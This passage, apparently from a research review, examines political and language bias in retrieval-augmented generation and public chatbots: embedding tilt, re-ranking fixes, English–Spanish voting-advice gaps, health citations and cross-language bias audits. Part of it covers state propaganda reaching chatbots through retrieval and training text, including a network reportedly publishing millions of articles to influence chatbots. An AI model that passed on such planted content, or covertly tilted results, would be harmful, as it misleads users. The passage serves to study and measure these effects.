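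A tilted embedding model also suits only the language model it was tuned for. The version that balances Llama 8B returns documents with a score of 0.40. If a developer later replaced Llama 8B with Llama 405B without changing the search, the answers would score about 1.0 × 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36, an unintended conservative lean. No version was tilted enough to balance Qwen2 7B, because that model had a strong liberal lean and its answers hardly changed with the documents.

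Kim and colleagues built a collection of 2,564 documents, half liberal and half conservative, and varied the proportions. The embedding model that worked best with the even split still worked best after small shifts, but the linear relationship broke down when the collection was very heavily tilted.

### Does the embedding model itself lean?

The score of −0.43 depends partly on what the collection contains, as with the popular topics in the fact-check search, so it doesn't show that GTE-base is biased toward liberal texts.

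*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) used GTE-base on a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. The top results scored −0.12. The questions and documents differed from those behind the −0.43 score, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the −0.43 came from the collection used there.

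Newer embedding models instead lean towards the side of the person asking. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, searched about 17,000 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one was slanted left and the other right. In one pair about the minimum wage, the first question was whether an increase would be a fair way to reduce inequality, and the second was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

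All five embedding models returned slightly more right-leaning articles, on average, for the right-leaning question in each pair. Tang and colleagues scored the top ten results from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). The average difference within a pair was 0.023 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.045 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so these differences amount to about one replacement in every nine pairs for Qwen3 and one in every four or five for OpenAI.

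Part of this is ordinary relevance, since a question about job losses should return articles about job losses. Keyword search, which only matches words, had a difference of 0.043. But a significant difference remained for every model after Tang and colleagues adjusted for how partisan each question's words were.

They also tested 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums, one for questions to liberals and one for questions to conservatives. Among the relevant articles, the difference was larger, between 0.07 and 0.19 for the embedding models. However, liberal and conservative users also asked about different topics. After the adjustment for vocabulary, the difference was no longer significant for two of the five models.

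An effect this small hardly matters for a single answer, but it matters more for someone who searches every day, because it always favours what that person already believes. For the same reason, an audit with only neutrally worded questions would miss it.

### When the model reads several documents

Kim and colleagues gave each language model one document, while most real systems supply several. Zhao and colleagues extended the relation by giving each position in the prompt its own weight:

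R_b = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L_b + ε

E₁ is the average score of the documents in first place, E₂ the average for second place, and so on. Suppose the weights for three positions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and L_b + ε is −0.1. If every question gets a conservative document (score 1) followed by two liberal ones (score −1), the predicted score is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If the same three documents are reordered so that the conservative one comes last, the prediction falls to −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.6.

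Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights without retraining anything. They kept liberal and conservative documents in separate collections and chose how often to draw from each collection for each position. This gave 36 mixes with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. They ran each mix through four 2024 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then fitted the weights to the results from four-fifths of the mixes and predicted the results for the rest.

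The predictions were good on politics, where R², the share of the variation in the answers' score that they explain, was between 0.899 and 0.987. On gender, R² was at least 0.987 with two documents but fell to 0.398 for Gemma with five. These figures show that the method can predict how a new mix of documents will affect answers to the same questions. The evidence is weaker for new questions. When Zhao and colleagues applied the weights to a second set of political questions, the mixes predicted to score zero always scored closer to zero than ordinary retrieval did, but their scores were not always close to zero.

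On politics, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the first documents, Mistral gave the most to the first and last, and Qwen weighted all of them about equally. An auditor who counts liberal and conservative documents but ignores their order would therefore miss part of the bias in a system built on Llama.

Zhao and colleagues then used the weights to choose documents. Their method, FARO, adjusts the relevance of each candidate document for each position:

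adjusted relevance = relevance − (μ/n)·w·a

Here n is the number of questions, w is the weight of the position, and a is 1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one. μ sets the strength and direction of the correction. Suppose there are 200 questions, μ is −20 and w is 0.5. A conservative document then gains 0.05 and a liberal one loses 0.05, so a conservative document with relevance 0.78 would rank above a liberal one with 0.85. FARO tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted score is between −0.1 and 0.1.

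These are the political results with five documents. In the last column, 1 means FARO kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 would mean it kept the five least relevant.

| Language model | Ordinary retrieval | With FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |

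After the correction, eight of the 12 political results across the three document counts were between −0.1 and 0.1. The exceptions were Gemma at all three counts and Qwen with two documents, where the correction overshot to 0.14.

Gemma's results also show that a score near zero can mislead. Without documents, it scored −0.10, but it refused to answer 89% of the questions, and each refusal counts as zero. The 11% it did answer must have averaged about −0.9. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the share of questions answered.

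### Retrieving both sides

A developer could run a separate search for each side instead of tilting one search. This needs an embedding model that can tell support from opposition, and many can't. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave models a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. A reranker lowered that only to 38.5%.

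Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments cut wrong-side results to 2%, but it also made the model less sensitive to the subject. On a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that were on the correct side but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding the reranker to the fine-tuned model undid most of the improvement, raising wrong-side results to 35.3%. A team that trains its embedding model to separate the two sides therefore also has to test the reranker.

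Other methods look for more than two views. *DIVERGE* (2026) turns an answer written from one viewpoint into a question and searches with that question. *PRISM* (2025) gives each news article a second embedding for its political lean, so that a search can look for articles close in subject but far apart in politics. *MULTI3IR* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of search, has 104,900 questions from the Stack Exchange forums, each with at least four perspectives taken from users' answers. A search must find at least one document for every perspective. The perspectives can only be as varied as the people who answered, and a category list written by one group of analysts has the same weakness.

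Even a balanced set of documents doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same American news story. They looked for slanted facts, meaning facts that only one of the articles used and that could sway a reader, even if true. The centrist articles had slanted facts too. Answers from eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including two from 2025, repeated between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts.

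The paper concludes that models repeat slanted facts from the right more than those from the centre. The evidence is thin, because the gap was only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points in the main test and was not statistically significant for any single model. There is better evidence that balanced retrieval produced answers with some slant from every side. Telling Qwen2-7B to be neutral reduced the slanted share of its answers from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also reduced their coverage of the other facts from 54% to 43%.

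### Shuffling the ranking

Earlier work tried to make retrieval fairer by adding chance. An ordinary search always puts the same document first, even if another is almost as relevant. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) samples many rankings instead, so that documents of similar relevance share the top places. A common version divides each document's similarity by a number called the temperature, τ, then turns the results into probabilities with the formula given earlier for label scores. A higher τ makes the ranking more random. If two documents have similarities of 0.82 and 0.80 and τ is 0.02, the more similar one ranks first 73% of the time and the other 27%.

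Shuffling the top results reduces political lean only if documents from the other side already rank near the top. When Kim and colleagues sampled from the top three and top eight documents, the political score hardly changed, because most of the top eight were liberal too.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, found the same limit in a small study of gender. Half of the biographies in the collection were of women, but an ordinary search gave them 12.5% of the exposure, a measure that gives more weight to higher-ranked results. Random sampling gave them 9.4%. Steering the sampling towards an even split raised women's exposure to 52.3%, but the share of people in the answers who were correctly cited from the retrieved texts fell from 86.5% to 61%. A simpler rule that tried to fill half the places with women gave them 29.2% of the exposure, with 87.5% of people correctly cited.

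### Other languages and other divides

All the political tests above used English texts and American politics. There seems to be no published test of whether a multilingual embedding model favours different political viewpoints in different languages. Tang and colleagues tested several multilingual models, but only in English.

Judging from related work, L_b is unlikely to be the same in every language, and the slope may not be either. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) found gender bias in older word embeddings for several European languages, and its size depended on which language the others were aligned to. Language models' own political lean also varies by language. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), where zero is neutral, the average score was −1.10 in English, −2.49 in Portuguese and 1.36 in Thai.

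A multilingual test would also have to separate a preference for a viewpoint from a preference for a language, because a search that favours Russian articles may thereby favour the Russian government's side. Searching translated pairs of opposing statements, one language at a time, would avoid this. But the translated pairs would still describe American disputes, so the test would also need pairs written by people who know each country's politics.

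Another limit is that the scale has only two sides, liberal and conservative. The question of whether sanctions on Russia backfire doesn't fit it, since politicians on both the left and the right have said that they do. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, measured support for China or the United States, and all 11 models leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) sorted articles about COVID-19 treatments into three kinds of ideological discourse and found that the answers reflected the discourse in the retrieved articles. The score b could be calculated for any two of the three kinds, but no single number would describe all three.

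### Who decides where zero is

In Kim and colleagues' political test, the statements that the models chose between were already labelled liberal or conservative, but the documents' scores depend on labels from GPT-4o-mini. When sorting documents into left, centre and right, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The task is hard for humans too, who agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Even random labelling errors would push the documents' score towards zero and make the slope look steeper. If GPT-4o-mini swapped left and right on one in ten one-sided documents, a true score of −0.54 would appear as −0.43, and a true slope of 0.8 would appear as 1.0.

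A judge that leaned to one side would cause a worse problem, because it would shift the zero point of the document scores. A developer who then tuned the search until the documents scored zero would build the judge's lean into the product.

Even with perfect labels, a score of zero means only that the model chose each side equally often on this list of questions. A model could score zero by taking the liberal side on every social question and the conservative side on every economic one. The score also depends on which statements are used. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the liberal statement is that animal agriculture significantly harms the environment and people should eat more plants, while the conservative statement is that eating meat is a personal choice. The first combines a factual claim with a recommendation, and a model that chose it for the factual claim would count as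 biased. Zhao and colleagues say that equal frequencies are a target for their test, not a rule for questions in general.

Making the answers politically neutral can also skew the evidence. For Llama 8B's answers to score zero, the retrieved documents have to score 0.40, which means about seven conservative documents for every three liberal ones. The answers would seem even-handed, but anyone who checked the sources would see a clear conservative lean. That is a poor tradeoff for a news archive, where readers are supposed to check the sources. Retrieving good documents from each side and telling the model to attribute their claims seems safer, though Lai and colleagues' results suggest that some slant would remain.

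A hidden tilt is also easy to misuse. Tang and colleagues warn that their methods for finding political signals in embeddings could be used to show people more of what they already believe. A developer who deliberately tilts a search should therefore publish the questions, the labels and the target score, so that people who would set the political scale's zero point elsewhere can object.

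## Chatbots and search summaries in public use

Kim and colleagues could swap one embedding model for another and measure how the answers changed. People outside OpenAI and Google can't do that with ChatGPT or AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. They can only ask the same question in two languages, grade the answers and read the citations. This can show a gap between the languages, but several hidden steps could have caused it.

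### Voting rules in English and Spanish

In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, the researchers used 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions built on disputed claims. They asked each chatbot every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 answers.

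Analysts compared the answers to ordinary questions with reference answers from official sources. An answer passed if it was correct, current and complete enough for a voter to act on. In English 71% passed, and in Spanish 55%, a gap of 16 points. (One passage of the report gives 14, which doesn't match its own totals.)

| Model | Passed in English | Points lost in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
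| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions per language, so GPT-5.5's drop could be due to chance, but the drops of more than 20 points almost certainly aren't.

Nearly two-thirds of the overall drop came from accurate answers that left out something important, such as a deadline or an accepted form of ID. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. Spanish answers were no shorter than English ones. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

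Spanish questions may also have led the chatbots to worse pages. Each model cited much the same mix of government, nonprofit and other sites in both languages, which offers little support for this explanation. But the comparison covers only the type of site, not the quality of the page. If a Spanish question led to a state's short Spanish page and the English question to its full guide, both would count as government sources.

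Only a third of the answers without any citations passed, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten did. De la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbot had probably not searched in these cases. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers had no citations, compared with one in six Spanish answers. If this also happened often on the ordinary questions, part of the gap between English and Spanish comes from the decision whether to search, and a better embedding model would not help with that part. Researchers could check this, because ISD logged whether a search took place for every model except Meta's and offers them its data.

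Some errors had little to do with language. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's old deadline for voters to fix a mismatched signature, five business days instead of five calendar days. Since systems from five companies made the same mistake, the most likely cause is that the old rule is easier to find online than the new one.

The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists have fact-checked many of these claims for years, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the chatbots might do worse on newer or more local rumours.

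ISD picked states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so the scores are probably lower than a national average would be. It also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards found in the public apps. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier test by two news organisations, Proof News and Factchequeado, found errors in more than half of Spanish election answers and 43% of English ones. The two tests used different questions and grading, so comparing them can't show whether the gap between Spanish and English answers has narrowed.

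### Whose health advice appears

A health question can draw on good sources from many countries, whereas a voter's question has one right answer per state. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) examines which sources appear for health searches. Zha and Chang took ten popular searches on each of 12 topics, from diabetes to acupuncture, and ran them in English on Google in 11 countries and in Chinese on Baidu, China's largest search engine. They repeated the searches in a local language in four of the 11 countries, which brought the overall total to 1,920 searches.

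With the country held fixed, the language of the search made a large difference to the share of citations that went to local sites.

| Country | Search in English | Search in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Someone in Seoul who searches in English therefore gets mostly foreign or international sources. They may well prefer English pages, and the source's country matters little for the symptoms of diabetes. It matters more for abortion, another of the 12 topics, because abortion law differs between countries.

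These percentages are rough because a site counted as local only if its address ended in the country's code, such as .kr. This excluded Korean hospitals with .com addresses and local hospitals' channels on YouTube, the site Google's summaries cited most in the United States. It is also unclear which language the Malaysian searches used, because the only non-English languages the paper lists are Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

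Zha and Chang say they can't tell whether Google passes over local sites or whether too few suitable ones exist. Korean health agencies presumably publish more in Korean than in English, so even an unbiased search would produce some of this pattern. The ordinary links below each summary could serve as a baseline. If they included English-language pages from Korean sites that the summary left out, scarcity would not be the explanation.

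The comparison between Google and Baidu is harder to interpret. Baidu's summaries most often cited Bohe, an independent medical site, followed by several of Baidu's own services. Google's heavy use of YouTube, which has the same parent company, seems similar. But Zha and Chang searched Baidu only from China and only in Chinese, so differences between the two could come from the company, the country or the language.

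In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of a shortage of pages from the effect of a product's behaviour by putting the same three mental-health questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. They asked the questions in seven languages in June and July 2026, repeating each one to get 90 answers per language. English answers had an average of 12.3 citations, compared with 9.2 for answers in the other languages.

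Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 citations per answer in every language. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited nothing. Perplexity found pages to cite for the same questions, so a shortage of pages can't fully explain ChatGPT's missing citations. ChatGPT also cited nothing in 23% of its Japanese answers, although there are many health sites in Japanese.

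Scarcity of material in a language seems to affect which pages appear. Spanish questions mostly led to Spanish pages on US government sites, and Ukrainian questions often led to material that foreign governments had written for refugees. But all the testers were in the United States, which may have made American pages more likely to appear.

Occasionally a citation shows an error in the search itself. A Hindi question about diagnosing depression produced a link to Broadway tickets for *Hamilton*, alongside pages about the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. An English question about anxiety medication produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, along with a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. The search had evidently matched similar words. Most errors are less obvious, and the companies don't disclose which model the free product uses, so Nguyen and colleagues could not reliably separate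 the model's contribution from the search's.

### False stories from foreign governments

Even a chatbot's wrong answers may be better than what an ordinary search would have shown. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, in English. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which also generated summaries. In one case, pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", all six chatbots rejected the premise.

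The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To compare AI answers with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and search summaries failed more often.

The standard is lenient towards search engines, because a search engine could pass with one sound link among several false ones. This strengthens the evidence that chatbots did best, but weakens the evidence that summaries did worst. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Bing's appeared for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its result rests on very few cases.

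AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. The chatbots therefore probably did better because of how they handled such pages, not because they avoided them. For example, ChatGPT's answer about a Taiwanese petition included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the failed answers from Anthropic's Claude than in its successful ones. These sources may have misled the model, or the stories with the most state coverage may have been the hardest to debunk.

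Citations also do not always show what an answer is based on. NPR mentions a Washington University study which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's summaries.

In a separate NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. When asked the kinds of questions typical users ask, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. For example, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

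Each chatbot gave only 20 such answers per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25% is an increase from two false answers to five. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The overall gap is better evidence than the differences between chatbots, though ten claims are a small sample.

Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the influence of state media on the Mandarin web. The chatbots' citations support this explanation, since they included Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin and no Sputnik site in English. The results by subject suggest that language explains only part of the gap.

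| Subject of the false claim | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Switching the topic from the West to Taiwan raised the failure rate by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. Switching the language from English to Mandarin raised it by only 5 points for Taiwan and 10 for the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. This explanation fits the English results well but the Mandarin results less well, because Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Mandarin. If the chatbots' searches missed that coverage, the problem would be retrieval rather than a shortage of sources.

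### Planted, or the only source available

Researchers disagree about why propaganda reaches these answers. One explanation is that someone plants it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard concluded a Moscow-based network called Pravda publishes false claims mainly to influence chatbots, not human readers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year.

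Another explanation is a data void, a subject that few reliable pages cover. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Both can be true, since a planted article is most likely to be retrieved when nothing competes with it. But the remedies differ, because companies can block a network of fake sites, while a void lasts until someone publishes reliable information and the search finds it.

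The sources that chatbots cite are better evidence of a network's effect than the number of articles it publishes. In the Mandarin test, chatbots cited Xinhua and Sputnik, which also publish for human readers, and AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that Chinese state media employees run, according to a French government agency. So chatbots do cite covert sites, but the audit gives no reason to think that these sites account for most of the false answers.

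Researchers could measure the effect of scarcity more directly by picking pairs of similar false stories that nobody has debunked, publishing a fact-check of one story in each pair, and asking chatbots about both stories before and after publication. A void in one language may be easy to fill with sources in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

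Trends over time are weaker evidence. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes two changes in between: chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. Web search may have exposed them to more propaganda. But a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so answering every question would probably have raised the rate even without search.

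### When the model learned the slant in training

The mostly reputable citations in De la Fuente and colleagues' election test can't show whether anyone had successfully manipulated the training data, though the researchers took them as a sign that nobody had. Citations point to pages that a search returned, but a model's answers also draw on training text that it can't cite.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues trace differences between a model's Chinese and English answers to state-controlled media in its training text. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated each pair of answers into one language so that raters could not tell which answer came from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants judged that answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't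 about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, as expected by chance.

To find the cause, the researchers compared a large public training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long stretches of wording with those articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models had evidently trained on similar text, because when given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they produced a nearly exact second half 3% to 10% of the time.

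The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on more Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Some of the slant therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and scripted news adds to it.

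This is much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of answers alone, but it doesn't prove the cause in commercial models, whose training data is secret. The articles also came at the end of Llama's training, which probably increased their effect. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison on models from 2026, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

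Blocking state media sites would not remove the slant, because other sites copy the wording. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been mostly unintentional, which is another reason not to assume that propaganda in an answer was published to influence chatbots.

A chatbot may favour Beijing when it answers in Mandarin because it retrieved a Xinhua article or because it learned Xinhua's phrasing in training. In NewsGuard's test, stock propaganda phrases appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones, and either cause could produce that difference.

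Refusals and filters can create gaps too. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because they often declined to answer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that during the 2024 elections, Microsoft's Copilot moderated election questions much more effectively in English than in German or Dutch.

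### Switching search off

Asking the same questions with search on and off separates training from retrieval more directly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, did this with questions about that day's news, which the models could not have learned in training. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. In the on-off comparison, models scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so background knowledge or the options must have helped the models without search.

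This shows how much the models depend on search, but not why they do worse in some languages. To find out why, researchers have to split the comparison by language and, ideally, add a third condition in which they supply the right article. These figures are invented.

| Condition | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 56% | 53% | 3 points |
| Search on | 91% | 79% | 12 points |
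| Right article supplied | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

Here the model reads Hindi almost as well as English once it has the article, so most of the 12-point gap comes from difficulty finding the article. If the gap stayed at 12 points with the article supplied, the cause would be how well the model reads Hindi. If answers to a question about Chinese politics were just as slanted with search off, that would suggest the slant comes from training.

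In the main test, with search on, all six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi. They averaged 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. Suzgun and colleagues blame retrieval, mainly because of the types of errors they found when they had three language models classify all 1,497. In 71.5% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had relied on a different source with different details, while in only 3.3% it had misread the right source. For instance, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, but chatbots answered from English pages that gave 10–12%.

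All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the classification behind those percentages is less reliable than it appears. A source counted as "wrong" may also be a reasonable one, because the correct answer was whatever the BBC article had reported. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. Suzgun and colleagues stress that English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, which doesn't by itself show that English sources dominated.

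French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish scores were all within 2.4 points of English, compared with ISD's 16-point gap for Spanish. The two results are compatible because most of ISD's gap came from missing details, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. A language gap that looks small on a multiple-choice test could therefore be larger for people who type their own questions and need a full answer.

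## Bias audits and adversarial tests across languages

Comparing a chatbot's answers in two languages usually means translating the questions. Translation changes the wording, the length and sometimes the meaning, so a difference between the answers may come from the translation rather than from the chatbot. Auditors who run the models themselves have more control because they can change one thing at a time, such as a name in a sentence or the collection a system searches.

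*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) describes an early test of whether reading a debate changes a model's opinions. A model rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, read a debate about the statement between two other copies of itself, and then rated it again. GPT-4 took more conservative positions on social questions in Chinese than in English. The researchers treated a rating that barely moved as a sign of strong bias. This is doubtful, because one of their statements was that 5G networks harm the population, and a model that keeps rejecting it after a debate is right. The test measures how firmly a model sticks to its answers, and later audits have mostly examined other questions.

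### Changing only the name

For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026), Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu had GPT-5.1 write sentences with a gap for a name. Each sentence gives enough evidence to determine its label. In one, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification. A model classifying diplomatic credibility should answer "not credible" whether the gap is filled with Sweden or Algeria. If the answer changes with the country, the name must be the cause, because the rest of the sentence is the same.

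The researchers filled the gaps with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories. There were four tasks for each kind of name and about 1,000 sentences per task. With 16 open models, three languages and four styles of prompt, this produced 1.9 billion data points. The score for one name in one sentence takes two steps:

s = Σ w(label) × P(label)

δ = (s − μ) / σ

P is the probability the model assigns to each label, and the weight w is positive for favourable labels and negative for unfavourable ones. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of s over all names placed in the same gap. A name's final score is its average δ over all sentences and tasks.

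Sweden scored 0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Models also favoured Western companies and penalised right-wing politicians, but those gaps were below 0.1. Some results reversed between tasks, which the averages don't show. Israel scored 0.15 on three of the tasks and −0.43 on the fourth, which was about breaches of international law.

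Dividing by σ makes the size of these scores hard to interpret. In this invented example, "credible" has a weight of 1 and "not credible" has −1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "credible" for Sweden | 10% | 55% |
| Sweden's s | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average s over all countries (μ) | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Sweden's δ | 2 | 2 |

Model A labels Sweden correctly and Model B doesn't, yet Sweden's δ is the same for both. The final score therefore measures how reliably a name scores above or below other names, not how often the name changes the label. An auditor who wants to know how many labels would be wrong has to count them separately.

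The same problem affects the comparison between languages. The absolute values of the scores averaged 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the English average is higher because the models were trained mainly on English. The names' ranking may also have varied more from sentence to sentence in the translated versions, which would lower the averages even if individual answers moved just as far.

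The direction of the bias is better established. Models favoured Western countries whether prompted in English, Chinese or Russian. Chinese and Russian names even scored slightly lower in their own languages than in English. This need not contradict Guey and colleagues' finding that models lean more towards China in Mandarin, because here the models labelled sentences that already contained the evidence. A model could repeat the Chinese government's opinions in Mandarin and still label a neutral sentence about a Chinese company unfavourably.

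Sentences written by a model may not resemble real text, so Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement on news sentences, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the names' scores on real text correlated with their scores on synthetic text at between 0.74 and 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking of names doesn't depend on GPT-5.1's invented sentences. However, GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real texts to remove clues such as gender and geography.

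The audit tests single sentences and includes no closed models. It also involves no search, so it applies to the labelling step of a news pipeline but not to how the pipeline selects passages.

### Posts that nobody translated

Another approach is to collect texts that people wrote in each language. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses 12,000 Reddit posts containing stereotypes about gender, race or religion, 3,000 each in English, Spanish, French and German. Only the search terms were translated, so the posts kept their local wording and references.

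The posts are local, but the sample still depends on the terms used to retrieve them. Sun began with English terms such as "caring" and "untrustworthy" and had three translation systems suggest equivalents. Sun normally kept a suggestion only if an embedding model gave it a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the English term. The sample would therefore miss a German stereotype with no close English counterpart, unless a post expressing it also contained one of the other terms.

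Later filtering also varied by language, so the four samples differ in more than language. Three native speakers had to agree on the type of stereotype and on whether it was positive or negative. By Sun's counts, 54% of the English candidates and 47% of the Spanish ones passed, compared with 85% in French and 87% in German. English and Spanish annotators had to come from particular countries, which may partly explain the difference.

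Each test offers a model two versions of a post, one stereotypical and one not. Grammar can reveal the answer in some languages, since the Spanish word for "engineer" is *ingeniero* for a man and *ingeniera* for a woman. Sun therefore left out both the person and the occupation and had the model choose between complete pairs. Each model answered ten times, and the score for an item is:

B = |X − 5| / 5

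X is the number of stereotypical choices out of ten. B is 0.4 whether a model picks the stereotype seven times or three, so the score measures how one-sided the choices are but not which side they favour. A model with no preference would average 0.246 rather than zero, because ten coin tosses usually don't split five to five.

| | Gender | Race | Religion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.250 |
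| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 | 0.284 |
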